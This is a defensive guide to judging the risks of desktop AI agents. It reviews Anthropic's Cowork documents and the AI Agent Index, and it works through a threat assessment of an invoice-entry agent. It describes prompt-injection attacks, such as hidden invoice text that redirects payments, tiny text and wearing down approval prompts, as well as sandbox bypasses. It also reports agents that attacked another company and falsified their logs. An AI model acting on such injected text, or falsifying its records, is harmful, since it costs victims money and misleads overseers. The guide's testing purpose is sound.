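The advice works better as a starting point than as a permanent rule, and it would be more useful if it treated sensitive data and risky actions separately. An agent that reads confidential sales figures and writes a draft report can do limited harm if it has no way to send data out, whereas an agent that handles only public information could cause a serious incident if it can post to the company's website.

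### How two universities responded

In a February 2026 notice, Syracuse University gave its users six reasons why it had disabled Cowork for everyone. Anthropic has since made changes that address some of them.

| Syracuse's reason in February | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No central record of activity | Enterprise customers can retrieve transcripts |
| History stored only on users' computers | Cloud history is in the user's Claude account, but administrators can't centrally delete local history |
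| Users might connect folders that hold student records | Administrators can restrict folders, but not for computer use |
| Prompt injection | Still possible |
| One switch for the whole university | Enterprise plans have roles for different groups |
| Cowork was a research preview | The preview has ended, but computer use and the EDR sensor are in beta |

Syracuse called the lack of records its most critical concern. It continued to offer Claude Code, which can also change files and run commands on a user's computer, and noted that the university's audit systems covered it. The decision therefore depended more on whether the university could check what the agent had done than on what the agent was able to do.

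Dartmouth College, by contrast, permits Cowork. Its *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, published in August, mostly repeats Anthropic's advice to connect few folders, use manual approval for risky tasks and be careful with scheduled ones. It also tells users to check Dartmouth's own rules on data sensitivity and, when appropriate, consult their managers and the data's owner, a step that a vendor couldn't supply. A researcher with a folder of interview transcripts would then have someone to ask before connecting it.

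Dartmouth also passes on to its users the responsibility for any message Claude sends, purchase it makes or file it changes. It assures them that Claude always asks before permanently deleting a file, but Anthropic makes an exception for computer use, which it is now bringing to company plans. An institution that copies a vendor's assurance therefore has to recheck it whenever the product gains a new way to act.

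## How an outside assessor should use vendor documents

An outside assessor, who judges an agent's risks for a buyer, a regulator or the public, often does that rechecking. Assessors usually start with the vendor's documents because the vendor knows the product best. But a single help article can contain a description of the engineering, a default setting, advice and a legal warning, and each needs a different kind of check.

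### Five kinds of statement

Anthropic's documents about Cowork and its models contain all five kinds:

| Kind | Example from Anthropic | What it is evidence for | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design description | A cloud session can't reach the user's home or company network | What the engineers built, or meant to build | That it works in every configuration |
| Default setting | Cowork asks before it permanently deletes a file | What a new user gets | What an existing user has now |
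| Measurement | Single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time | How one model did in one test | How a whole product or a later model would do |
| Advice to users | Block banking and healthcare apps | A risk the vendor knows about and leaves partly to users | That users follow the advice |
| Disclaimer | The chances of an attack are "still non-zero" | That the vendor doesn't promise complete protection | How large the risk is |

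A design description is more useful when outsiders can inspect the design. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust those products. He praises Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post as an exception. Anthropic has also published the code of Claude Code's sandbox so that others can audit it.

Even a well-documented design can fail in practice. Before version 0.0.16, Claude Code's sandbox software let code send requests to any address if the user had approved none, which should have been the strictest setting. The security company Adversa AI's profile, *Claude Cowork Agent Security Risks*, lists this flaw among its references.

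To check that a cloud session can't reach the company's network, an assessor could put a harmless page on an internal server and ask Claude to fetch it with code. The request has to come from the code, because Claude may be able to open the same page through the browser on an employee's computer.

An assessor can easily check a default setting with a new account on the buyer's plan. They can ask Cowork to delete a dummy file, note whether a prompt appears, and repeat the test on an account that someone has used for months. Gradual releases complicate this because two employees who follow the same instructions on the same day may see different screens. Anthropic warns users who no longer see separate "Chat" and "Cowork" options that some steps in its safety article may look different.

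For a measurement such as the 0.1% figure, an assessor should ask which model and safeguards the vendor tested and how many attempts the attackers had, then repeat part of the test on the product the buyer will use.

Some vendor statements can be mistaken for measurements. For example, Anthropic says that in auto mode Claude "blocks anything it determines to be unsafe". That would be true even if the check missed half of all dangerous actions, because the statement covers only the actions that the check recognises as unsafe.

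A vendor's safety advice often shows where the product's own protections end. If Anthropic tells users to block banking apps, an assessor can infer that Claude might otherwise see what is in them. To find out whether people follow the advice, the assessor could watch ten employees set up the agent and count how many block anything. If only two do, their company needs a setting it can enforce centrally.

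Anthropic used exactly the same disclaimer in February and November 2026. Between those dates, its list of safety measures grew from two to six, and the article began to cover an agent that could control the desktop. The risk probably changed over that period, so an assessor can't use the disclaimer to judge how large it is. The assessor should ask for a measured rate instead, and have a lawyer read the contract to find out who would bear a loss.

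### What the AI Agent Index found, and what it could not find

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, tested how much outsiders can learn from documents. It has 45 fields for each of 30 prominent agents, such as whether the agent runs in a sandbox and whether a third party has tested it. The researchers used public information and correspondence with developers, and did no experimental testing.

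Seven of the researchers did this work, and each covered the same fields for every agent, so one person made all the judgments about sandboxing, for example. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Of the 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23.

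Developers often documented the underlying model rather than the whole agent. This can mislead a buyer, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. The whole agent can be hard to assess, as with HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer decides what the agent does, so HubSpot can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into Breeze but published neither the method nor the results, so an assessor can conclude that a test took place, but not that Breeze passed it.

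Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. The counts of 25 and 23 are of agents for which they found no public information. Some of the developers may have run thorough tests and kept the results private, so it would be wrong to report that 23 of the agents had never had an outside test.

An assessor with access to the product can sometimes quickly check what the documents leave out. For four agents that run on their own, including HubSpot's and IBM's, the researchers found no documented way to stop them. Anyone with an account could start a long, harmless task and try to stop it. Unpublished safety tests are harder to check because the assessor has to ask the vendor for them. If the vendor refuses, the buyer still doesn't know whether the agent is unsafe, but has good reason to give it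 less access.

The Index covers agents as they were on 31 December 2025, so it leaves out Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work, which both came out in 2026. Since then, Anthropic has reported attack rates and described its own security failures, OpenAI has released results for its automatic reviewer and for GPT-Red, and PromptArmor and Gray Swan have tested models from several companies. An assessor should therefore not quote the Index's counts as current. But Anthropic and OpenAI were already among the most open companies in the Index, so their new reports are weak evidence of whether the less open ones have improved.

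### How Cowork's documents changed in 2026

The Archive Team, a volunteer group that saves web pages, has a copy of Anthropic's safety article for Cowork from 10 February 2026. Anthropic then described Cowork as a research preview for Macs. The article listed two safety measures, model training and content classifiers, and five precautions for users. By 24 November it listed six measures and ten precautions, with new material on scheduled tasks, computer use and deletion protection.

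The accounts of where Cowork runs code changed even more. They include Anthropic's own documents, Adversa AI's profile, and a news article from the software publication InfoQ (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Source | Where Cowork ran code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic, safety article | Not stated |
| 25 May | Anthropic, engineering post | In a virtual machine on the user's computer, with the agent loop now outside it |
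| June | Anthropic, architecture page | The same, except for some early customers |
| July | InfoQ | Originally in a full virtual machine that also held the agent |
| August | Adversa AI | Directly on the user's computer, with no virtual machine |
| 24 November | Anthropic, safety article | On Anthropic's servers |

The February article didn't mention isolation, but Cowork had a virtual machine from the start. Anyone who took the omission as proof that there was no isolation would have been wrong, just as it is wrong to read "None found" as "None".

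The May and November accounts differ because Anthropic moved the work to the cloud. In June, Anthropic told organisations that had joined during the research preview that its new architecture page did not apply to them yet, because they were still on the older design. Two companies that asked on the same day how Cowork isolated code could therefore have received different answers, both correct.

Adversa AI is probably wrong that Cowork has no isolation. Its evidence is a page in which Anthropic explains that computer use has no sandbox. That is true of clicks and typing on the user's screen, but Adversa AI applied it to the whole product, including shell commands, which, according to Anthropic's May and June documents, run in a virtual machine. The error affected Cowork's score, which was 0 out of 3 for isolation and 2 out of 15 for its defences overall.

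Adversa AI also gave Cowork 0 out of 3 for monitoring. It correctly reported that Anthropic's audit logs had left out Cowork. But it also reported that Cowork had no link to companies' own logging systems, whereas Anthropic's June page directs administrators to the event stream.

An assessor can't settle a third disagreement from documents. Adversa AI maintains that classifiers check only the screenshots taken during computer use, while Anthropic has said since February that it scans all untrusted content. An assessor could place the same harmless test injection in a web page, a local file and a connector's results, then see which of them Cowork flags. A missing warning wouldn't prove that the content wasn't scanned, because a classifier can scan an injection and fail to recognise it.

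### Keeping a dated record

An assessor who wants the findings to remain useful can keep a record like this:

1. Save a copy of each page with its address and the date. Vendors overwrite their help articles, and a public archive may not have the version that matters. Staufer and colleagues archived every web source they linked.
2. Write down the plan, operating system, app version, model and settings to which the page applies.
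3. Copy out each statement that matters to the decision, and note which of the five kinds it is.
4. Test the statement on the buyer's own configuration with harmless data, and save the result next to the page.
5. Repeat the test when the product changes or the live page no longer matches the saved copy.

If an assessor writes "Claude Code has a sandbox" without giving the version, readers can't tell whether known sandbox flaws affected the assessment. The statement may be true of every recent release, but security researchers found two ways around the sandbox in versions 2.0.24 to 2.1.89, according to the references in Adversa AI's profile.

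Cloud products are harder to identify by version because the vendor can change its servers without installing anything on the customer's computers. The assessor should therefore record the test date in place of a version number, and retest on a schedule as well as after announced updates. Few assessors could repeat every test after every change, so they should give priority to the few limits on which the buyer's decision depends. For example, if a company approved an agent because it couldn't send email, the assessor should test that limit every month.

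### Secondary sources

News articles and security profiles also go out of date, and their writers can introduce mistakes when they summarise. One research note from the Cloud Security Alliance is labelled unofficial and AI-assisted. Its figures may well be right, but an assessor should trace each one to the original paper and check what the researchers measured. The assessor should leave out any figure they can't trace.

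Even a careful summary from a researcher's own university can differ from the final paper. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* announced the Index on 20 February 2026. Some of its numbers differ from those in the version of the paper for a conference in June:

| Finding | February announcement | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fields with no public information, out of 1,350 | 198 | 227 |
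| Agents with known security incidents or concerns | 5 | 8 |
| Safety fields with no information, browser agents | 64% | 60% |
| Safety fields with no information, enterprise agents | 63% | 66% |
| Safety fields with no information, chat agents | 43% | 44% |

The main findings, such as the four system cards, are the same in the announcement and the paper. But the announcement ranked browser agents first for missing safety information, while enterprise agents have the larger share in the paper. A journalist who relied on the announcement would now name the wrong group.

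Original sources contain errors too. In their findings, Staufer and colleagues count four agents with their own system cards, but a case study later in the paper describes ChatGPT Agent as one of only two. Four is the better number to use because the findings name all four agents.

### What vendors know and what outsiders can test

Vendors know things that no outsider could discover, such as the credential theft in Anthropic's internal red-team exercise. An embarrassing result like this deserves more trust than a flattering one because the company had little to gain by inventing it, although Anthropic also chose which failures to publish.

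Vendors can also miss flaws in their own products. Outsiders reported the theft of files through an approved address and the three flaws in how Claude Code opened projects. But security companies have commercial interests too, so an assessor should examine their tests as closely as the vendor's.

Most outsiders can do only black-box testing, which means using the product as a customer would. This can prove that an attack works, but it is much less informative when an attack fails. If a hostile email has no effect, the tester can't tell whether the model ignored it, a classifier caught it or a network rule blocked the final step. The difference matters to a company that plans to loosen the network rule. With access to logs, the tester could see how far the attack got.

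Vendors can design some features so that outsiders can check them without special access. ChatGPT Agent attached a digital signature to each web request, so a website's owner could confirm where the request came from. It was the only agent in the Index to do this.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on much deeper access. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, which black-box testers don't see.

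OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice, the second time with a fuller set of transcripts, after METR pointed out gaps in the data. The records were still incomplete, and they were so long that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Some logs were also misleading because the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of them.

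OpenAI attached conditions to this access. It set the period METR could investigate, could remove any non-public information from the report, and limited the number of direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies. It knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It still stands by its conclusions, and states at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

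METR's openness about these terms makes the report more credible, because readers can take them into account. The terms still limit what anyone can conclude from it. For example, METR did not check OpenAI's own account of the incident, so nobody should cite METR as having confirmed it. Other assessors should also disclose who paid, who set the scope, what they saw and who could change the text.

A tester working without the vendor's invitation has more freedom to choose what to test and publish the results, but sees less than an invited one. A buyer does best with evidence from both. According to The Decoder, METR has urged AI companies to record agents' misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's investigation.

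### Audits due from 2026 onwards

Outside scrutiny of the largest AI companies is about to become more regular. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models.

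The accord is voluntary, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). Board reviews and standards for the companies' controls are not due until January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), so companies may hire auditors before anyone has settled the standards those auditors could use. Microsoft did not sign, so the accord doesn't cover its agent features for Windows.

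Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor on these deadlines, and Faisal also credits Semafor, so an assessor should count them as one source. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* cites the White House, whose own statement would be better evidence than any of these three accounts.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers of frontier AI to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028, so a company that buys an agent in early 2027 can't expect to see one. The law may also not cover smaller companies that build agents on another developer's model.

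A buyer of a computer-use agent needs to know whether the auditors examined the whole product or only the model. The buyer should check that the audit report names the product, the plan and the date of the tests, and that the auditor tried the controls the buyer intends to rely on.

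## A worked threat assessment of a desktop agent

A threat assessment sets out what could go wrong with a system, how much harm would follow and what to do about it. In this example, a building firm wants a desktop agent to read supplier invoices from email and enter them into its accounting website. The firm and all numbers about its invoices, attackers, tests and losses are invented, but the products, settings and published findings are real.

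The firm's one bookkeeper spends nearly 17 hours a month entering 200 invoices, at five minutes each. The firm hopes the agent will do most of this work.

### Step 1: Fix the product, settings and task

An agent's risks depend on its settings, so the assessor first records exactly what the firm will use.

| Item | The firm's record |
|---|---|
| Product | Claude Cowork in the Chrome side panel, with the extension's version, the model and the date |
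| Plan | Team |
| Where it runs | Anthropic's cloud, with the browser on the bookkeeper's computer |
| Settings | Manual approval, one approved website, no tools for sending email, and computer use, web search and memory switched off |
| Task | Enter invoices from existing suppliers as draft bills |

The task needs only a mailbox and one website, so the firm has no reason to give the agent the whole screen. The firm chose Claude in Chrome because an owner can restrict it to a list of approved sites. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a restrictive list for organisations with sensitive data, and a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. The bookkeeper therefore sets up a new profile and signs in only to the accounting website.

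The same article strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts or to open work accounts that hold sensitive company data. Using an accounting website arguably does both. The firm may still go ahead, but its managers should know they are going against the maker's advice.

The approval mode needs more attention than the other settings. According to Anthropic, new tasks in the Chrome side panel start in Auto. An owner can make Manual the default again, but employees who have already picked a mode keep it, and anyone can switch during a session. To hold the bookkeeper to Manual, the owner has to remove Auto from the menu. The assessor should then check whether Skip is still available.

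The assessor also lists the features that appear on the bookkeeper's screen, because help articles can be out of date. On 10 September 2026, Harmonic Security found a beta feature called Dispatch on a Team plan, although Anthropic's documentation listed the feature only for Pro and Max.

### Step 2: List what the agent can read and change

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to start with what they want to protect, not with attacks. The firm wants to protect its money, its suppliers' bank details, the accuracy of its accounts and the prices it has negotiated. Microsoft also tells teams to decide which actions the system must never take. The firm rules out changing a supplier's bank details and approving a payment.

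The assessor then follows the data through the system as it really works. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends documenting data flows, trust boundaries and the permissions of each tool. For this agent, the read paths are:

| What the agent reads | Who can put text there |
|---|---|
| The bookkeeper's request | The bookkeeper |
| Emails in the invoices mailbox | Anyone who knows the address |
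| Attached invoices, including scans | Anyone who knows the address |
| Bills and supplier records on the accounting website | Staff, though some of the text comes from invoices |

The write paths, before the firm removes any rights, are:

| What the agent can change | Worst likely result |
|---|---|
| Draft bills | The firm pays a false or inflated bill |
| Existing suppliers' bank details | A payment goes to a thief |
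| New supplier records | The firm pays a supplier that doesn't exist |
| Messages sent from the accounting website | One supplier learns another's prices |

The bookkeeper's request and the supplier list as it stood before the agent's first run are inside the trust boundary. Everything that arrives by email is outside it, even mail from a supplier the firm has used for years.

The accounting website can contain text from both sides of the boundary. If the agent copies a note from an invoice into a bill on Monday, it may read a stranger's words on Tuesday on what looks like the firm's own page. Microsoft warns that AI systems often fail between components, where people assume that another component has checked the content. The assessor therefore treats every free-text field on the website as outside the boundary.

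Since the agent reads outside content and can take harmful actions, it meets both of Anthropic's conditions for a successful injection.

### Step 3: Work out the attacks and accidents

Assessors use published checklists to find dangers they might otherwise miss. The oldest in common use is STRIDE, named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* explains that an assessor checks each element of a data-flow diagram for all six.

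| STRIDE category | Meaning | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A thief writes as a real supplier |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Hidden text leads the agent to alter bank details |
| Repudiation | Denying an action afterwards | The website's log names the bookkeeper, so nobody can show who made the change |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data | The agent sends out another supplier's prices |
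| Denial of service | Overloading a system | Thousands of junk invoices stop the real ones getting through |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights improperly | A stranger who can only send email gets to use the bookkeeper's rights |

STRIDE is quick and works for almost any software, but it was not designed for agents. It doesn't prompt the assessor to think about an agent's memory, or about a bookkeeper who trusts the agent too much.

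*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), from a non-profit known for its lists of security risks, covers those gaps. It introduces ten risks and links most of them to real incidents: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. The firm has only one agent, so it can skip the risk of insecure messages between agents. Exploitation of human trust adds a danger that STRIDE missed. The agent might give a confident but false reason for a new account number, and the bookkeeper might accept it.

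MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems, helps the assessor judge which threats have evidence behind them. It describes attackers' techniques, with case studies and countermeasures. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity rating for each technique, based on evidence that it works. A "feasible" rating, for example, means that the technique has been shown to work in a research setting. An assessor with limited time can test the better-proven techniques first.

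NCSC-NZ and its partner agencies recommend both OWASP's work and ATLAS, but warned in May 2026 that ATLAS and OWASP's separate list for language models may miss attacks unique to agents. ATLAS has been filling this gap. Days later, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and a move to monthly releases. The assessor should therefore note which month's version of ATLAS they used.

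Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year of attacks by the company's red team. Human approval was the weakness the testers exploited most consistently. They got round it by wearing people down with requests, or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. Microsoft also lists visual attacks on computer-use agents, such as text too small for a person to read, and attacks in which something the agent reads early in a session biases what it does later. It considers testing for both mandatory for any agent that handles live data.

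*A2AS* (2025) describes an invoice with hidden text that makes an AI assistant replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's, and notes that staff can't be relied on to check every invoice when there are many. *GreyZone* (2026) tried to redirect a payment through a note in an invoice sent to a banking assistant. The assistant asked the user to confirm the payment, as its instructions required. This safeguard is useful, but it relies on the user to notice if the payee is wrong.

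From all this, the assessor chooses five attacks to test:

- **Changed bank details:** hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to replace a known supplier's account number.
- **False supplier:** an email that seems to come from the firm's director asks the agent to add a new supplier.
- **Tiny text:** a scanned invoice contains text that the model can read but the bookkeeper can't, telling the agent to enter a higher amount.
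- **Early influence:** the first email in a batch states that one supplier's bills no longer need checking, and a false bill from that supplier comes later.
- **Leaked prices:** an invoice asks the agent to put another supplier's prices in a message sent from the accounting website.

Some losses can happen without an injection. The agent could misread £1,540 as £15,400, or confuse two suppliers with similar names. A thief could also send an ordinary-looking invoice with a new account number. An injection filter would not flag it because it contains no hidden instructions, and the invoice might fool a human bookkeeper too.

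The six agencies also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding harm that arises from how parts of a system interact. Suppose the agent enters a bill, but its session ends before it can report success. The bookkeeper, seeing no report, enters the bill again, and the firm pays twice. Both acted reasonably, so a search for one faulty part would miss the problem.

### Step 4: Turn documented claims into tests

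The assessor now lists the statements that the firm's safety depends on. Most describe a design or a default setting, and one gives a measurement. Each needs a test that could show that it is false for this firm.

| Documented claim | Evidence so far | Result that would refute it here |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Claude in Chrome succeed less than 0.08% of the time | Anthropic's internal test of Claude Opus 4.8 | Two or more successes in the 300 trials of Step 5 |
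| Claude asks before it opens a financial site | Anthropic's help article | It opens the accounting website without asking |
| Claude can open only approved sites | Anthropic's help article | It follows a link in a test invoice to a harmless page elsewhere |
| An owner can remove Auto mode | Anthropic's guide for company plans | Auto still appears when the bookkeeper signs in |
| Claude can't use a blocked email tool | Anthropic's description of tool settings | A test email arrives |
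| The password never reaches Claude | Anthropic's description of its link with 1Password | A unique test password appears in the session or the event log |
| The agent's account can't change bank details | The accounting website's help pages | A tester signed in to that account changes them |

The 0.08% figure comes from a test that combined attack techniques already known to work. It applies to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released newer models. If the true rate in the firm's trials were 0.08%, 300 trials would produce at least one success about 21% of the time, so a single success would be weak evidence against the figure. They would produce two or more only about 2.5% of the time, so two successes would be good evidence that the figure is too low for this firm's invoices, even if it is accurate for Anthropic's test.

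It is unclear whether Claude will ask before opening the firm's accounting website. The Cloud Security Alliance reported that Anthropic blocks banking sites by default, but Anthropic's article says Claude asks for permission first. An accounting website also may not count as a financial site. The firm can check with a one-minute test on the site it uses.

1Password, a password manager, can fill in a login without showing Claude the password. This follows Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, which advises developers to keep credentials outside the boundary around the agent. A hijacked agent could still misuse the account once it has signed in.

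### Step 5: Test with fake data and test accounts

No test should touch the firm's money or its real suppliers. The assessor creates a new mailbox and a test company on the accounting website. The company has no bank connection, and its ten fictional suppliers have account numbers that can't receive money. OpenAI's booking demonstration, which uses a fictional reservation, is a good example to follow. It includes a rehearsal that runs a real browser without calling the AI model, so a tester can find faults in the set-up before running the AI model.

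The tests then go as follows:

1. Give the agent 50 clean invoices and count its mistakes, since clumsiness can make an agent look safe. Anthropic also lists entering sensitive data among the things Claude in Chrome may not do, so the agent might refuse part of the work.
2. In the test company, give the agent's account the right to change bank details. Without it, the website would stop the change, and the assessor couldn't tell whether the model had obeyed the attacker.
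3. Run 60 trials of each of the five attacks, in the least restrictive mode the bookkeeper can select. Start a new session each time and vary the wording and layout.
4. After each trial, check the records on the website instead of relying on the agent's report. Note separately whether the agent attempted the harmful step and whether it succeeded.
5. Take away the right to change bank details, and confirm that neither the agent nor a person using its account can change them.

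Varying the wording matters because a defence may recognise only familiar attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark for defences against prompt injection. In one test, a user asks an agent to pay a bill containing hidden instructions. A filter called PIGuard stripped out the standard attack text, so the standard attack never succeeded. The benchmark therefore also generates attacks that adapt to the defence. The firm's assessor should rewrite some failed attacks by hand and report those results separately, because each attempt depends on the one before.

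Suppose none of the 300 trials ends in a successful attack. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 5% for each attack, with 60 trials, and about 1% for all the attacks pooled, with 300. The 1% limit applies only when each attack makes up a fifth of the attempts. A thief who discovers that tiny text works best will use only that attack, and the tests have ruled out only success rates above about 5% for it.

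Taken together, the 5% limits are slightly too low, because each has its own chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all five hold, the assessor can use a 99% confidence limit for each attack, which is about 7.4%. Lowering the 95% confidence limit to 1% for every attack would take 300 trials of each, or 1,500 in all.

### Step 6: Estimate the exposure

The assessor assumes the firm receives 10 hostile documents a year. Multiplying that by the attack success rate gives the expected number of incidents a year. A 1% success rate gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 incidents a year, or one every ten years on average, and a 5% rate gives 0.5 a year, or one every two years.

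The assessor assumes that each incident diverts a £20,000 payment. If the agent's account can't change bank details, an incident instead produces a bad draft bill, which costs £200 of staff time to find and correct. These numbers are invented, and all the figures below depend on them.

| | Success rate of 1% | Success rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents a year | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 9.6% | 40.1% |
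| Expected yearly loss if the agent can change bank details | £2,000 | £10,000 |
| Expected yearly loss if it can't | £20 | £100 |

Removing the right cuts the expected loss by 99%. The expected number of incidents stays the same, because the agent is no better at resisting hostile text. The 1% and 5% rates are upper limits from tests in which no attack succeeded, so the true rates may be much lower.

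Real accounting software may only partly support this restriction. *Xero*, a help article by Tina of the bookkeeping service Datamolino, explains that since 29 June 2026 the accounting program Xero has required a special permission to change an existing contact's bank details. But a user without that permission can still enter bank details when creating a new contact through Datamolino. If the firm's website worked the same way, an agent that couldn't change a real supplier's account could still create a false supplier. The firm would also have to block new suppliers, or have someone check each one before paying it.

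The restriction also leaves the bookkeeper to decide whether to update the record when an invoice shows a new account number, and the bookkeeper might copy the thief's account number from the invoice. The firm therefore needs a rule that someone calls the supplier before the record is changed, using a phone number already on file.

Microsoft warns against ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood, because a one-in-a-million failure can happen thousands of times a day in a large product. It recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. This firm handles too few invoices for rare failures to become daily events, but an expected loss of £2,000 could still mislead its managers, because the firm would lose nothing in most years and £20,000 in a bad one. The calculation is useful for comparing two sets of permissions, but it's a poor reason to ignore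 a loss the firm couldn't afford.

### Step 7: Write the decision

The assessor recommends a three-month trial in which the agent enters draft bills from existing suppliers. If the bookkeeper needs two minutes to check each draft, the firm saves about 10 hours a month. The finance director accepts the remaining risk and can end the trial at any time. The trial has four conditions:

1. The agent's account can't change bank details, add suppliers, approve payments or send messages.
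2. The bookkeeper compares every draft with the original invoice before releasing it for payment.
3. Someone phones the supplier about any new account number.
4. The assessor repeats the permission tests every month.

The second condition relies on the accounting website's approval step instead of Cowork's prompts. Manual mode would produce 1,600 prompts a month at eight per invoice, and people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. Microsoft recommends basing approval requests on the underlying action instead of the agent's description of it. The draft bill does this because it shows the amount and payee that the website has recorded.

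If the website can't withhold those rights, the assessor recommends against the trial. The agent could instead put the invoice data in a spreadsheet without signing in to the accounts, and the bookkeeper could check and import it. This is slower, but it removes nearly all the write paths.

The written decision also states the remaining risk. A false bill could get past a tired bookkeeper, and the agent could misread an amount. Invoices and prices go to Anthropic's servers. The trial departs from Anthropic's advice on financial accounts and from the six agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Limiting the agent to drafts makes its actions less risky but doesn't make the data any less sensitive.

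Some events reopen the assessment before the three months are up:

- Anthropic changes the model, the default approval mode or the place where tasks run.
- The accounting website changes its permissions.
- The firm wants to add a task, a connector or another website.
- Anyone finds a bill or supplier record that nobody can explain.
- A researcher publishes a working attack on the product.

### Where the method fails

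The tests' worst weakness is that they cover only attacks the assessor thought of. Before PromptArmor's demonstration, for example, an assessor could have tried dozens of unapproved addresses, seen every request fail, and still missed the theft through Anthropic's own storage service.

The figure of 10 hostile documents a year has no evidence behind it. If the true number is 100, the expected number of incidents rises to between 1 and 5 a year. The firm could replace the guess with a count of suspicious invoices from the past year, but the count would leave out any that nobody noticed. Attackers may also send more hostile documents once they learn that a firm uses an agent.

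NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that agents may act differently during an evaluation than in real use, and that small differences in wording can change the results. They think the gaps in current methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. A test company with ten suppliers and no payment history may look artificial to a model, so the assessor should make the fake records as realistic as possible.

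The permission limits are more reliable because they don't depend on these estimates. If the website correctly blocks the agent's account from changing bank details, it will do so whether the firm receives 10 hostile documents or 1,000, even if the attack is new. The monthly tests therefore concentrate on permissions.
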